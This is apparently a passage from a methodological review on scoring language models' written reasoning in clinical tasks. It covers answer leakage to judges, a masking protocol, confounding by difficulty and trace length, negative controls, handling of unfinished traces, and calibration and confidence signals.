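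*Brittlebench* (2026) removes the model's final answer from the trace "to avoid bias", but still shows the judge the correct answer and asks it to disregard whether the model was right. The judge's scores for different aspects of reasoning all correlated with one another at 0.9 or more, which suggests that they reflect a single overall impression.

Leakage can also corrupt the measure of accuracy. *CLExEval* (2026) describes a case in which a model's trace contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further down. Automated judges were given the true diagnosis and the whole trace, and they gave the wrong answer full credit, while human experts gave it none. If confident reasoning makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer, trace scores and measured accuracy will rise together for that reason alone.

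A correlation with accuracy is poor evidence that a score measures reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that traces with correct answers satisfied more of a judge's criteria, and concludes that the scores are "meaningful indicators of reasoning quality". They may well be, but a judge that scored reasoning higher because the answer was correct would produce the same correlation.

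### Traces that give the answer away

Withholding the answer key does not keep the correct answer out of the score if the judge can solve the problem itself. Sun and colleagues found that their judges often worked out the answer before checking whether the solution agreed with it. If the trace states its conclusion, such a judge can check that conclusion without assessing the argument.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed an early way to control for stated conclusions. They train a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ from the question $x_i$, the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, or both. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the simulator predicts correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and let $k = 1$ for the leaking explanations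 and $k = 0$ for the others. Then

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Suppose that 180 of 200 explanations leak. Those 180 raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, and the other 20 raise it from 60% to 65%. The plain average gain is 36.5 points, while LAS is 22.5. The adjustment keeps the leaking explanations from dominating the score, but they still raise it by stating the answer.

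People also tend to prefer explanations that leak the answer. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Clinical traces usually end with a diagnosis or prognosis, so all of them may leak, and LAS is undefined without a non-leaking group.

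Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead measure what an explanation adds to a bare statement of the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the bare statement $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, $g'$, predicts the answer $y$ from $b$ alone, and another, $g$, predicts it from $b$ and the explanation $r$:

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

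If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A wrong answer can also get a positive REV if the explanation adds new information that supports it, so REV does not depend directly on whether the answer is correct. The weakness is that $b$ contains the answer. If $g'$ copies the answer from $b$ and assigns it a probability of 0.98, even a perfect explanation can score only about 0.02.

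Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of REV and offer *RORA*, which trains the evaluating model to ignore the words that leak. It works in three stages:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the answer away.
2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, so that the same explanation exists in a version for "true" and a version for "false".
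3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty if it does not work equally well on each. It can no longer rely on the rewritten words.

The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when this model sees the explanation, compared with a model that sees only the question. On true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, they tested what happens when someone adds the answer to a good explanation:

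| Explanation | RORA | Same method without leak protection | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column make sense. Without protection, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts that support it. RORA ranks the facts well above the bare answer, and its score hardly changes when the answer is added. It also correlated better than REV with people's ratings of individual explanations (0.36 against 0.05). But it measures only how informative an explanation is, not whether it is true. A clinical team would also need enough labelled traces to train several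 models. For most trace scores, changing what the judge sees is easier.

### A masking protocol

Researchers can combine these precautions as follows.

1. Remove the final answer from each trace, along with any earlier sentence that states it, and put the same marker in every gap. Leave the findings and inferences in place.
2. Ask a separate model which answer the masked trace reached. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses a suitable reader for multiple-choice questions. It sees the trace and the list of option letters, but not the question or the key, and returns a letter or "N" for none.
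3. Give the judge the patient's record and the masked trace. Withhold the correct answer, the outcome, any earlier scores and the name of the model. The three judges in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) worked without knowing the model, the difficulty of the problem or whether the answer was correct, so this is practical.
4. Have someone else mark the final answers without seeing the traces.
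5. Show the judge the official answer and have it grade each masked trace twice more in separate sessions, once with the correct conclusion attached and once with a plausible wrong one.

Masking will not be perfect. Jiang, Lu and colleagues warn that simply blanking out the leaking words does not work for free text, where the leak and the useful content are hard to separate. For example, a reader can guess the prognosis from a trace that says a man is too weak for more treatment. That inference is part of the reasoning the score should measure, so a correct guess in step 2 does not always mean that the masking failed. But a capable judge may still work out the conclusion, so step 5 measures how much the judge's marks depend on it.

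Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions about survival, 120 of them correctly, and a judge scores its written reasoning out of ten.

| | Correct conclusion attached | Wrong conclusion attached | Conclusion masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 traces that led to right answers | 7.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 80 traces that led to wrong answers | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

In an ordinary study, the judge would see each trace with its own conclusion, so the average scores would be 7.4 for right answers and 5.0 for wrong ones, a gap of 2.4 points. With the conclusions masked, the gap is 0.8 points.

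The attached conclusions account for the rest. A correct conclusion adds 2.0 points to the first group of traces and 1.2 to the second, an average of 1.6. We need the average because a new conclusion may not match the steps before it, and a careful judge should penalise that mismatch. The penalty widens the difference between correct and wrong conclusions in the first group, where the wrong conclusion doesn't fit, and narrows it in the second, where the correct one doesn't fit. If the penalty is the same size in both groups, it cancels out in the average. In the second group, attaching the correct conclusion raised the score because it was correct, even though the reasoning did not support it.

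So two-thirds of the original gap came from the judge's knowledge of the answer. If marks within each group are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, masking lowers the correlation with accuracy from 0.62 to 0.25 and the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.65. A paper should report the figures from before and after masking, with confidence intervals that treat traces about the same patient as related.

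A judge that cannot see the correct answer can still miss flaws in the reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct mathematical solutions, and three judges still gave them an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Mixing some deliberately damaged traces in with the masked ones would show whether the judge can recognise bad reasoning at all.

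### When dependence on the answer is legitimate

A clinician might object that keeping the correct answer out of the score discards important information. Reasoning that leads to the wrong drug is usually bad reasoning, and nobody can grade a medical argument without knowing medicine. Li and colleagues define a rationale's correctness as covering both its steps and its answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that struggles to tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. Hase and colleagues also say that leaking the answer does not make an explanation bad, since good explanations usually do so.

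Much of this is right, but it supports using a judge who knows medicine, not telling the judge how the case ended. The difference is clearest in prognosis. An oncologist who predicts death for patients with an 80% chance of dying within a year has reasoned well, but will still be wrong for one in five of them. If the judge lowers her score for the patients who survive, the score changes only because of luck.

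The objection is stronger for questions that medical knowledge can settle. In the gout example, the model described both drugs competently and then chose the wrong one. Masking hides that last step, so the trace would get a better mark than it deserves. A researcher can detect the bad final step, without telling the judge which drug was correct, by asking the blinded judge which answer the steps support and checking whether the model gave that answer.

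How much the correct answer may influence a score also depends on how the score is used. A teacher who wants one mark for a trainee's overall performance can reasonably count the diagnosis. A developer choosing traces to train a new model wants both sound reasoning and right answers, so a score that combines them may do little harm, though it can let through traces with bad reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that models built to score individual steps score flawed reasoning too generously when the answer is correct, and that optimising them only for picking right answers makes their scores depend even more on the answer.

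If knowledge of the correct answer affects a reasoning score, the score cannot be used to show that better reasoning goes with higher accuracy, because it already includes accuracy. It also cannot identify answers that are right for the wrong reasons, because the correct answer hides the flaw in the reasoning. A score that worked well because the judge knew the answer may work much less well on the ward, where nobody knows the answer yet.

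## Holding difficulty, length and missing traces constant

A trace score that uses no information about the correct answer can still correlate with accuracy, because easier cases can raise both. In a textbook case of appendicitis, a model will probably list the right findings in a sensible order and name the right disease, but it might have named the disease just as readily without writing anything first.

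Difficulty affects both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), where models question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis, all five models did worse as the cases got harder. The best, Kimi-K2.5, was right in 54% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones. In *SciVQR* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific questions with images, scores for the written reasoning also fell from easy questions to hard ones.

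Traces can get worse on hard questions even when the answer is right. Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, gave GPT-3, an early language model, short puzzles with the correct answers and asked it to explain the answers. Its explanations supported the answers about as well as people's did on easy puzzles, but clearly less well on hard ones. Its grammar was as good as people's at every level of difficulty, so a score based on fluency would not have shown the decline.

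To see how this produces a correlation, suppose one model answers 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and a judge labels each trace tidy or untidy.

| | Tidy traces | Right | Untidy traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard cases | 30 | 15 (50%) | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| All cases | 110 | 87 (79%) | 90 | 53 (59%) |

Tidiness makes no difference to accuracy among the easy cases or among the hard ones. Over all 200 cases, answers with tidy traces are 20 points more accurate because most tidy traces belong to easy cases. All the cases come from a single model, so analysing each model separately does not remove this confounding by difficulty. A clinician could still use tidiness as a sign that a case is easy, but tidying a trace would not make its answer more likely to be right.

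### Direct answering as a negative control

Researchers seldom know how hard a case is for a particular model. They can learn a lot about this by asking the model to answer the same cases without written reasoning and testing whether the trace score also predicts which of those answers are correct.

Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control outcome. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, require that the supposed cause has no effect on the control outcome, and that the control outcome shares the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest. A direct answer meets the first condition because the model gives it in a separate run, without the trace. It largely meets the second because both runs share the same patient, the same gaps in the model's knowledge and any mistakes in the answer key.

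Suppose the model in the example is also right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones when it answers directly, without writing a trace. Its direct answers are then 79% accurate on the cases that had tidy traces and 59% accurate on the rest. The same 20-point gap remains, although no trace could have contributed to it. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that an association with an outcome the treatment can't affect must come from bias. If a trace score predicts the accuracy of answers that the model gave without a trace, case difficulty or something else the two runs share explains at least part of the score's association with accuracy.

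It is harder to estimate how much of the gap comes from the traces. If the gap were 20 points with reasoning and 12 without, crediting the traces with the other eight would assume that difficulty lowers both kinds of accuracy equally. But reasoning may go wrong more often on hard cases. *Negative controls*, a discussion of the method's caveats, points out that measurement error or missing data can create an association with the control, and that opposing biases can cancel and hide one. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

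The model must also give its direct answer without reasoning first. Some recent models reason before they answer even when the user sees only the answer. Unseen reasoning similar to the trace under study may have improved their "direct" answers, in which case the control would overstate the role of difficulty.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

Wu and colleagues made this comparison with 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from hospital records, case reports and online consultations. The eight types of task included diagnosis, extraction, coding and summarisation. Each model received every case twice, once to answer directly and once with a reasoning prompt. A model's overall score is the average of its task scores, which are accuracy, F1 or ROUGE depending on the task.

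Reasoning lowered the overall scores of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest when answering directly, fell from 44.8 to 43.3 out of 100, DeepSeek R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. No model gained more than 2.2 points, and ten of the 13 that improved gained less than one. Wu and colleagues also tested four of the models with four other wordings of each prompt and found average losses of 2.0 to 3.1 points, so the original wording doesn't explain the result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

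Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning harms weaker models more. They sorted the models into fifths by direct-answering score, and the average relative loss rose from 5.8% in the top fifth to 9.9% in the bottom fifth. A straight line fits these averages closely ($R^2 = 0.973$), but there are only five of them, and individual models vary far more than the averages do. Within the top fifth, one version of Qwen3 lost 0.9% and another lost 16%.

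The pattern also depends on measuring losses as percentages. In the full table of results, the average loss is about 2.4 to 2.6 points in each of the top four quintiles and a little under 2 points in the bottom one. Weaker models lose a larger share of their score mainly because their scores are lower to begin with.

#### Cases with longer traces

For four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the cases in each task by the number of words in the trace and cut them into ten equal groups. In each group they compared the score with reasoning, $S^{\text{reason}}$, to the score with direct answering on the same cases, $S^{\text{direct}}$:

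$$\text{relative change} = \frac{S^{\text{reason}} - S^{\text{direct}}}{S^{\text{direct}}}$$

Both scores fell as traces got longer, but the direct scores fell much less. The relative loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o, and from about 5% to 22% for the medical model Me-LLaMA-70B. A falling direct score would make the same loss in points a larger percentage, but the direct score would have to fall by two-thirds for this alone to triple the percentage.

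Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the growing loss. That seems right if difficulty affects both ways of answering equally, but length may still not be the cause, because reasoning could be riskier on hard cases whatever its length. They also sorted the cases by the length of the traces from the same run in which they measured the loss. If a model makes a reasoning error by chance in that run, it may write more and answer wrongly, while its direct answer is unaffected. Sorting the cases by the length of a second, independent trace would remove this problem.

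#### Cases with better-grounded traces

Wu and colleagues did a similar analysis for something closer to a quality score. A program called cTAKES extracted the medical concepts from the patient's text, $C_x$, and from the trace, $C_r$. They then computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

Coverage is the share of concepts in the patient's record that appear in the model's reasoning. It is calculated like concept recall, but with the record in place of a reference trace. Overlap is also lower when the reasoning includes concepts that are not in the record.

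Accuracy with reasoning rose steadily from the tenth of cases with the least overlap to the tenth with the most. Accuracy under direct answering rose as well, so part of the association must come from the cases rather than from the reasoning. One likely reason is that a short, clear record contains few concepts, so the reasoning can easily cover them all and the question is easy to answer.

The relative loss from reasoning also shrank as overlap increased, and difficulty explains this less readily. The shrinkage fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that staying close to the patient's record makes reasoning more reliable, but it also fits the view that reasoning does the most damage on hard cases, which happen to have low overlap. Some of the shrinkage may be arithmetic. If reasoning lowers scores by three points at every level of overlap and the direct score rises from 30 to 50, the relative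 loss falls from 10% to 6% even though the loss in points stays the same. To show that grounding itself matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the case the same.

Two further analyses include no comparison with direct answering. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in traces that led to wrong answers, but cases full of laboratory values may simply be harder. On three tasks based on hospital records, a judge model found false or unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 27.5% of Me-LLaMA-70B's. The judge had access to the correct answers, which may have influenced its verdicts.

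### Length within and between questions

A longer trace has more chances to include the required steps, which raises its step coverage. If length is also related to accuracy, it can create or hide a correlation between step coverage and accuracy.

Shorter traces tend to accompany right answers. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a clinical evaluation of DeepSeek R1 in which responses under 5,000 characters were much more likely to be correct. But this correlation doesn't show that a model should write less. In *Medmarks*, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models wrote more on medical questions that they got wrong, yet both became more accurate on nearly every benchmark when the researchers set them to a higher reasoning effort. Hard questions led to both the long traces and the wrong answers.

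Comparing several traces for the same question holds difficulty constant. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten models write 16 traces for each of about 500 mathematics and science questions. They subtracted each question's average from the length and correctness of its traces, then correlated the remainders. Questions that a model always or never got right dropped out because their traces did not differ in correctness. For most models, shorter traces for the same question were still more often right, so difficulty does not fully explain the link between length and accuracy. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Longer traces may therefore be wrong more often mostly because they contain more dead ends.

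The relation between trace length and accuracy also varies with difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length makes little difference on easy questions or on the hardest ones, because the model gets the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong at almost any length. On questions the model can sometimes solve, accuracy is highest when the trace is about as long as the average correct trace, or slightly shorter.

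Comparisons within and between questions can even give opposite results. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analysed how long people spent on visual puzzles. Hard puzzles took longer and more people failed them, so across puzzles more time went with more failure. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent longer than people who failed, perhaps because some of those who failed gave up. The two patterns nearly cancelled, so time and success might have seemed barely related from the pooled data alone.

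### Traces that never reach an answer

Some traces reach a length limit before the model answers, and others end in an answer the grading program can't read. In *Medmarks*, one model hit a limit of 32,000 tokens on 13% of its attempts, and small and medically trained models were more likely to lose credit for correct answers in an unexpected format. Meditron and OpenBio lost well over a third of their predictions this way in *OncoReason*. Researchers must leave these cases out, count them as wrong or try to recover an answer, and their choice can determine the result.

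*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a limit on reasoning length can matter. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B on maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses. The model got credit for a pair only if it diagnosed both patients correctly. With a limit of 3,000 tokens for reasoning, it gave no usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases, nearly always because it reached the limit. The researchers then asked it to finish those cases.

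| Method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 116 of 217 (53.5%) |
| Reasoning, unfinished cases count as wrong | 98 of 217 (45.2%) |
| Reasoning, pairs with an unfinished case left out | 98 of 135 (72.6%) |
| Reasoning, last diagnosis stated in the unfinished trace | 129 of 217 (59.4%) |
| Reasoning, model asked to finish | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |

Reasoning looks 8 points worse than direct answering, 10 points better or 19 points better, depending on how unfinished cases are treated. The 19-point advantage is the least trustworthy because it compares reasoning on 135 pairs with direct answering on all 217. A fair comparison would use the direct answers for the same 135 pairs.

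The unfinished cases were not a random sample, since the model was right in 57% of them once it had finished, compared with 84% of the others. Adewuyi and colleagues found an explicit diagnosis in 75 of the 94 unfinished traces, and in 67 of those the model gave the same diagnosis when asked to finish. If these cases are counted as wrong, accuracy therefore partly reflects the model's ability to stop, as well as its ability to diagnose. This is one model on one benchmark, and it was allowed to write far more when reasoning than when answering directly, but missing answers can distort accuracy in other studies too.

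Missing traces can distort a correlation as badly as they distort accuracy. Suppose a model attempts 100 cases and finishes 80. Half of the finished traces score high and half score low, and 80% of the answers in each half are right. The other 20 traces break off partway. When the researchers let the model finish them, all 20 score low and 10 of the answers are right.

| Treatment of the 20 unfinished traces | High-score answers right | Low-score answers right | Correlation |
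|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 |
| Finished, then scored | 32 of 40 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0.11 |
| Low score, counted as wrong | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 0.27 |

Leaving out the failures hides a weak association, and counting them as low-scoring and wrong more than doubles it. A score that penalises repetition would behave similarly in *MamaReason*. In a typical unfinished trace, about half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with about 5% in a finished one. Within each group, repetition was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The score would therefore hardly predict accuracy among finished traces, but it would seem to predict it very well if every unfinished trace were counted as wrong.

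A paper should therefore report the number of failures for each model and prompt, and give the correlation under each way of handling them. Direct answers also show whether the failed cases were harder to begin with.

### A regression that holds these things constant

A researcher can combine these comparisons in one logistic regression. It needs several traces for each case, so the model must run with some randomness, and several direct answers. For trace $k$ of case $i$, let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

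$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ik}=1)}{P(Y_{ik}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(S_{ik} - \bar{S}_i) + \beta_B\,\bar{S}_i + \beta_D\,D_i + \beta_L \log_2 L_{ik} + u_i$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is the trace score in standard deviations from the overall average, $\bar{S}_i$ is the average score of the traces for that case, $D_i$ is the share of direct answers that are right, and $L_{ik}$ is the trace's length divided by the median length. The left side is the log odds of a right answer, so adding $\beta$ to it multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. The values in this table are invented.

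| Term | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | −0.8 | A trace of median length on an average-scoring case that the model never gets right directly has a 31% chance of a right answer. |
| $\beta_W$ | 0.3 | Among traces for the same case, one standard deviation more in score multiplies the odds by 1.35. |
| $\beta_B$ | 0.5 | Cases whose traces score one standard deviation higher on average have 1.65 times the odds. |
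| $\beta_D$ | 2.0 | Cases that the model always gets right directly have 7.4 times the odds of cases that it never does. |
| $\beta_L$ | −0.4 | Doubling the length multiplies the odds by 0.67. |
| $u_i$ | varies by case | Whatever else makes this case easier or harder for the model. |

$\beta_W$ is more informative than $\beta_B$ because it compares traces written by the same model about the same patient. A $\beta_W$ of 0.3 would raise a 60% chance of being right to 67%. Direct answers measure difficulty imperfectly, so $\beta_B$ will still reflect some differences in difficulty. Splitting the score into these two parts, as Wang does for correctness, keeps those differences out of $\beta_W$.

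Feng and colleagues fit a simpler version with one measure of the trace and a separate intercept for each question. They fit it to each model separately because models differ in style. For example, one model may check everything twice, which can lengthen its traces without making it less accurate. With only one trace per case, a researcher can't estimate $\beta_W$ and can only compare different cases.

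Adding length to the regression may not improve the analysis, because it can remove part of the benefit of good reasoning from $\beta_W$. Suppose one trace identifies the right disease immediately and stops, while another for the same patient pursues two wrong diagnoses and never recovers. The first is short because its reasoning was good, but a regression that holds length constant compares it only with other short traces. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) also suggests that length partly reflects content, since invented facts became noticeably more common in its medical traces at the fifth step.

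Wang's puzzles show how large such a change can be. Successful attempts took longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, by 0.241 on a logarithmic scale. When Wang also held the number of edits constant, the difference fell to 0.125. Making those edits was part of how people spent the extra time, so the drop does not show that half of the original difference was spurious.

Researchers can safely adjust for things that were settled before the model began to write, such as the type of task, the length of the patient's record and the direct answers. Adjusting for the number of steps, the confidence expressed in the trace or whether the trace was finished is less safe, because these are settled later. Leaving out unfinished traces also adjusts for whether the trace was finished. Trace length depends on both how much the model usually writes and how the reasoning went, so a paper should report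 $\beta_W$ with and without adjusting for it. Better still, researchers can choose the reasoning effort at random for each run, so that the variation in length it causes is independent of how the reasoning went.

Even a large $\beta_W$ would not prove that the trace produced the answer. In some runs, the model may happen to identify the right disease before it writes anything, which could lead to both a better trace and a correct answer. Ruling this out requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes, and the result may differ between easy and hard cases.

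## Testing prediction on new cases

To warn clinicians of wrong answers, a trace score has to work on cases that were not used to choose it. Anyone who tries ten scores and five cut-offs on the same 200 cases will probably find a combination that works well on those cases by luck.

A sound test goes like this:

1. Divide the cases into a development set and a test set, with all of a patient's records on the same side.
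2. Use the development set to choose the score, the judge's prompt and the cut-off below which an answer counts as suspect. Then freeze all three.
3. Score the test cases and report the AUROC, along with the share of errors the cut-off catches and the share of right answers it wrongly flags.
4. Check calibration, meaning whether answers with a stated 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time.
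5. Find out whether the score adds anything to signals that are already available, such as the model's own answer probability.

*Circe* (2026), which tests a way for language models to evaluate their own answers, follows the first three steps. It randomly assigns a fifth of each benchmark's questions to development, chooses its settings on those, and reports results only for the rest. Besides the AUROC, it reports how many wrong answers are accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of the right ones. A hospital that can tolerate few false alarms may care more about that figure.

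Calibration needs its own check because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a clinician who reads 0.98 as a probability will be badly misled. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by its size $n_b$:

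$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), four open models answered 1,552 questions from eight years of the Spanish residency exam without writing out their reasoning. The models were overconfident, giving their chosen options an average probability of 91% to 99% but answering only 62% to 76% of the questions correctly. These probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest. Medical training made one model less overconfident than its base model but left its AUROC almost unchanged.

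Poor calibration is often easy to repair. For each exam, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues sorted the model's answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence. They then used the accuracy of the group that matched a new answer's confidence as the estimated chance that the answer was right.

Researchers should also report which answers the AUROC compares. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that an AUROC pooled across problems mixes the ability to tell hard problems from easy ones with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same problem. A clinician deciding which patients' answers to double-check can use both abilities, but a program that picks the best of several answers for one patient needs the second.

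### What the score adds to other signals

Suppose that the model's answer probability has an AUROC of 0.80 and a trace score has one of 0.70. The trace score may still be worthless in practice if it only flags answers that already have low probabilities. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the gaps between the average right and wrong answer on each signal, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals among answers that are all right or all wrong. If both signals are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the best combination has

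$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $d_1$ is 1.19 and $d_2$ is 0.74.

| Correlation between the two signals | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the trace score adds nothing to the existing signals. To measure what the score adds on real cases, researchers can fit two logistic regressions on the development set, one with the existing signals and one that also includes the trace score, and compare them on the test set.

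The test can include many existing signals. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence in medical consultations. Ten use the probabilities of individual tokens, 13 use agreement among repeated answers, and four use the model's own statement of its confidence.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a natural alternative to reasoning scores because it requires no judge. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, models answered 7,200 four-option questions five times each. They gave an average of 2.25 different answers when the majority answer was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. If these counts were normally distributed, the gap would give an AUROC of roughly 0.74. Outside medicine, agreement among eight answers reached an average AUROC of 0.878 in *TrAC* (2026). The paper's own method did better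 and needs only one trace. But a control with shuffled traces reached 0.681, so some of this kind of signal does not depend on intact reasoning.

Agreement can also give false confidence in a model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that agreement correlates with correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but the correlation never exceeds 0.6. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when its agreement was 0.8 or higher. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* likewise finds that agreement made the leading models it tested look more reliable than they were.

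A trace score might add information that these signals lack. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also asked their models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and a judge model compared the reasons with physicians' commentaries. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers came with a clinically unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option. The models were no less confident in these answers than in the soundly reasoned ones. The judge made some mistakes that inflate these percentages, and no physician checked its grading. Because all of these answers were correct, a score that caught the unsound reasons would measure something new but might not predict errors any better.

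### Perplexity as a rival signal

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested a signal that ignores the reasoning altogether. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text of a case report up to the diagnosis and measured how predictable it found each proposed diagnosis. For a diagnosis of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ after case text $c$, the perplexity is

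$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})\right)$$

GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 wrote lists of ten diagnoses for 392 published cases in 2023, and physicians marked which diagnoses were correct. When perplexity was later measured, the median was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones. A perplexity of 43 means that the tokens had, on a geometric average, a 1 in 43 chance of coming next.

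The AUROC was 0.666, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.644 to 0.689. Hirosawa and colleagues then tested how much of this performance came from wording alone. A model that used only superficial features, such as the length of the diagnosis, how common its words were and whether they appeared in the case, reached 0.639. In the same analysis, perplexity alone reached 0.671, and combining it with the superficial features gave 0.694. Perplexity therefore adds some predictive power to these features, but they could account for most of its apparent predictive power.

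Perplexity works much less well for choosing among the diagnoses on one list. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average wrong one in about 90% of lists that contained it, but a few very unlikely candidates can raise that average. Of the 340 GPT-4 lists that contained the correct diagnosis, ranking by perplexity would have put it first in only 82 (about 24%), while GPT-4 had put it first in 214. The scoring model's training data may also have included some of these case reports, which would make the correct diagnoses look more predictable than they would be for a new patient.

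### A rubric that does not use the answer

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, developed a trace score that could work on new patients because it doesn't require the correct answer. A judge model sees the question, the options, the trace and the answer the model chose, sometimes with background facts. It grades whether the trace supports the chosen answer. The general criteria and their weights are use of evidence (0.30), connection to the answer (0.25), understanding of the task (0.20), coherence (0.20) and structure (0.05). Two further criteria depend on the subject, and for medical questions they are factual correctness and application to the patient. The score is

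$$Q = 0.75\,Q_{\text{general}} + 0.25\,Q_{\text{subject}} - P$$

where $P$ is a penalty for severe flaws, and the result always stays between 0 and 1. An output without a readable answer gets zero and counts as wrong, which can create some correlation with accuracy by itself.

The judge is instructed to use medical knowledge, so it may work out the answer and mark down traces that reach a different one. This is acceptable for prediction, because a clinician could run the same judge on a new patient, but the score might then reflect little more than whether a second model agrees with the diagnosis. A good test would also collect the judge's own answer to each question and check whether $Q$ predicts errors better than disagreement between the two models' answers does.

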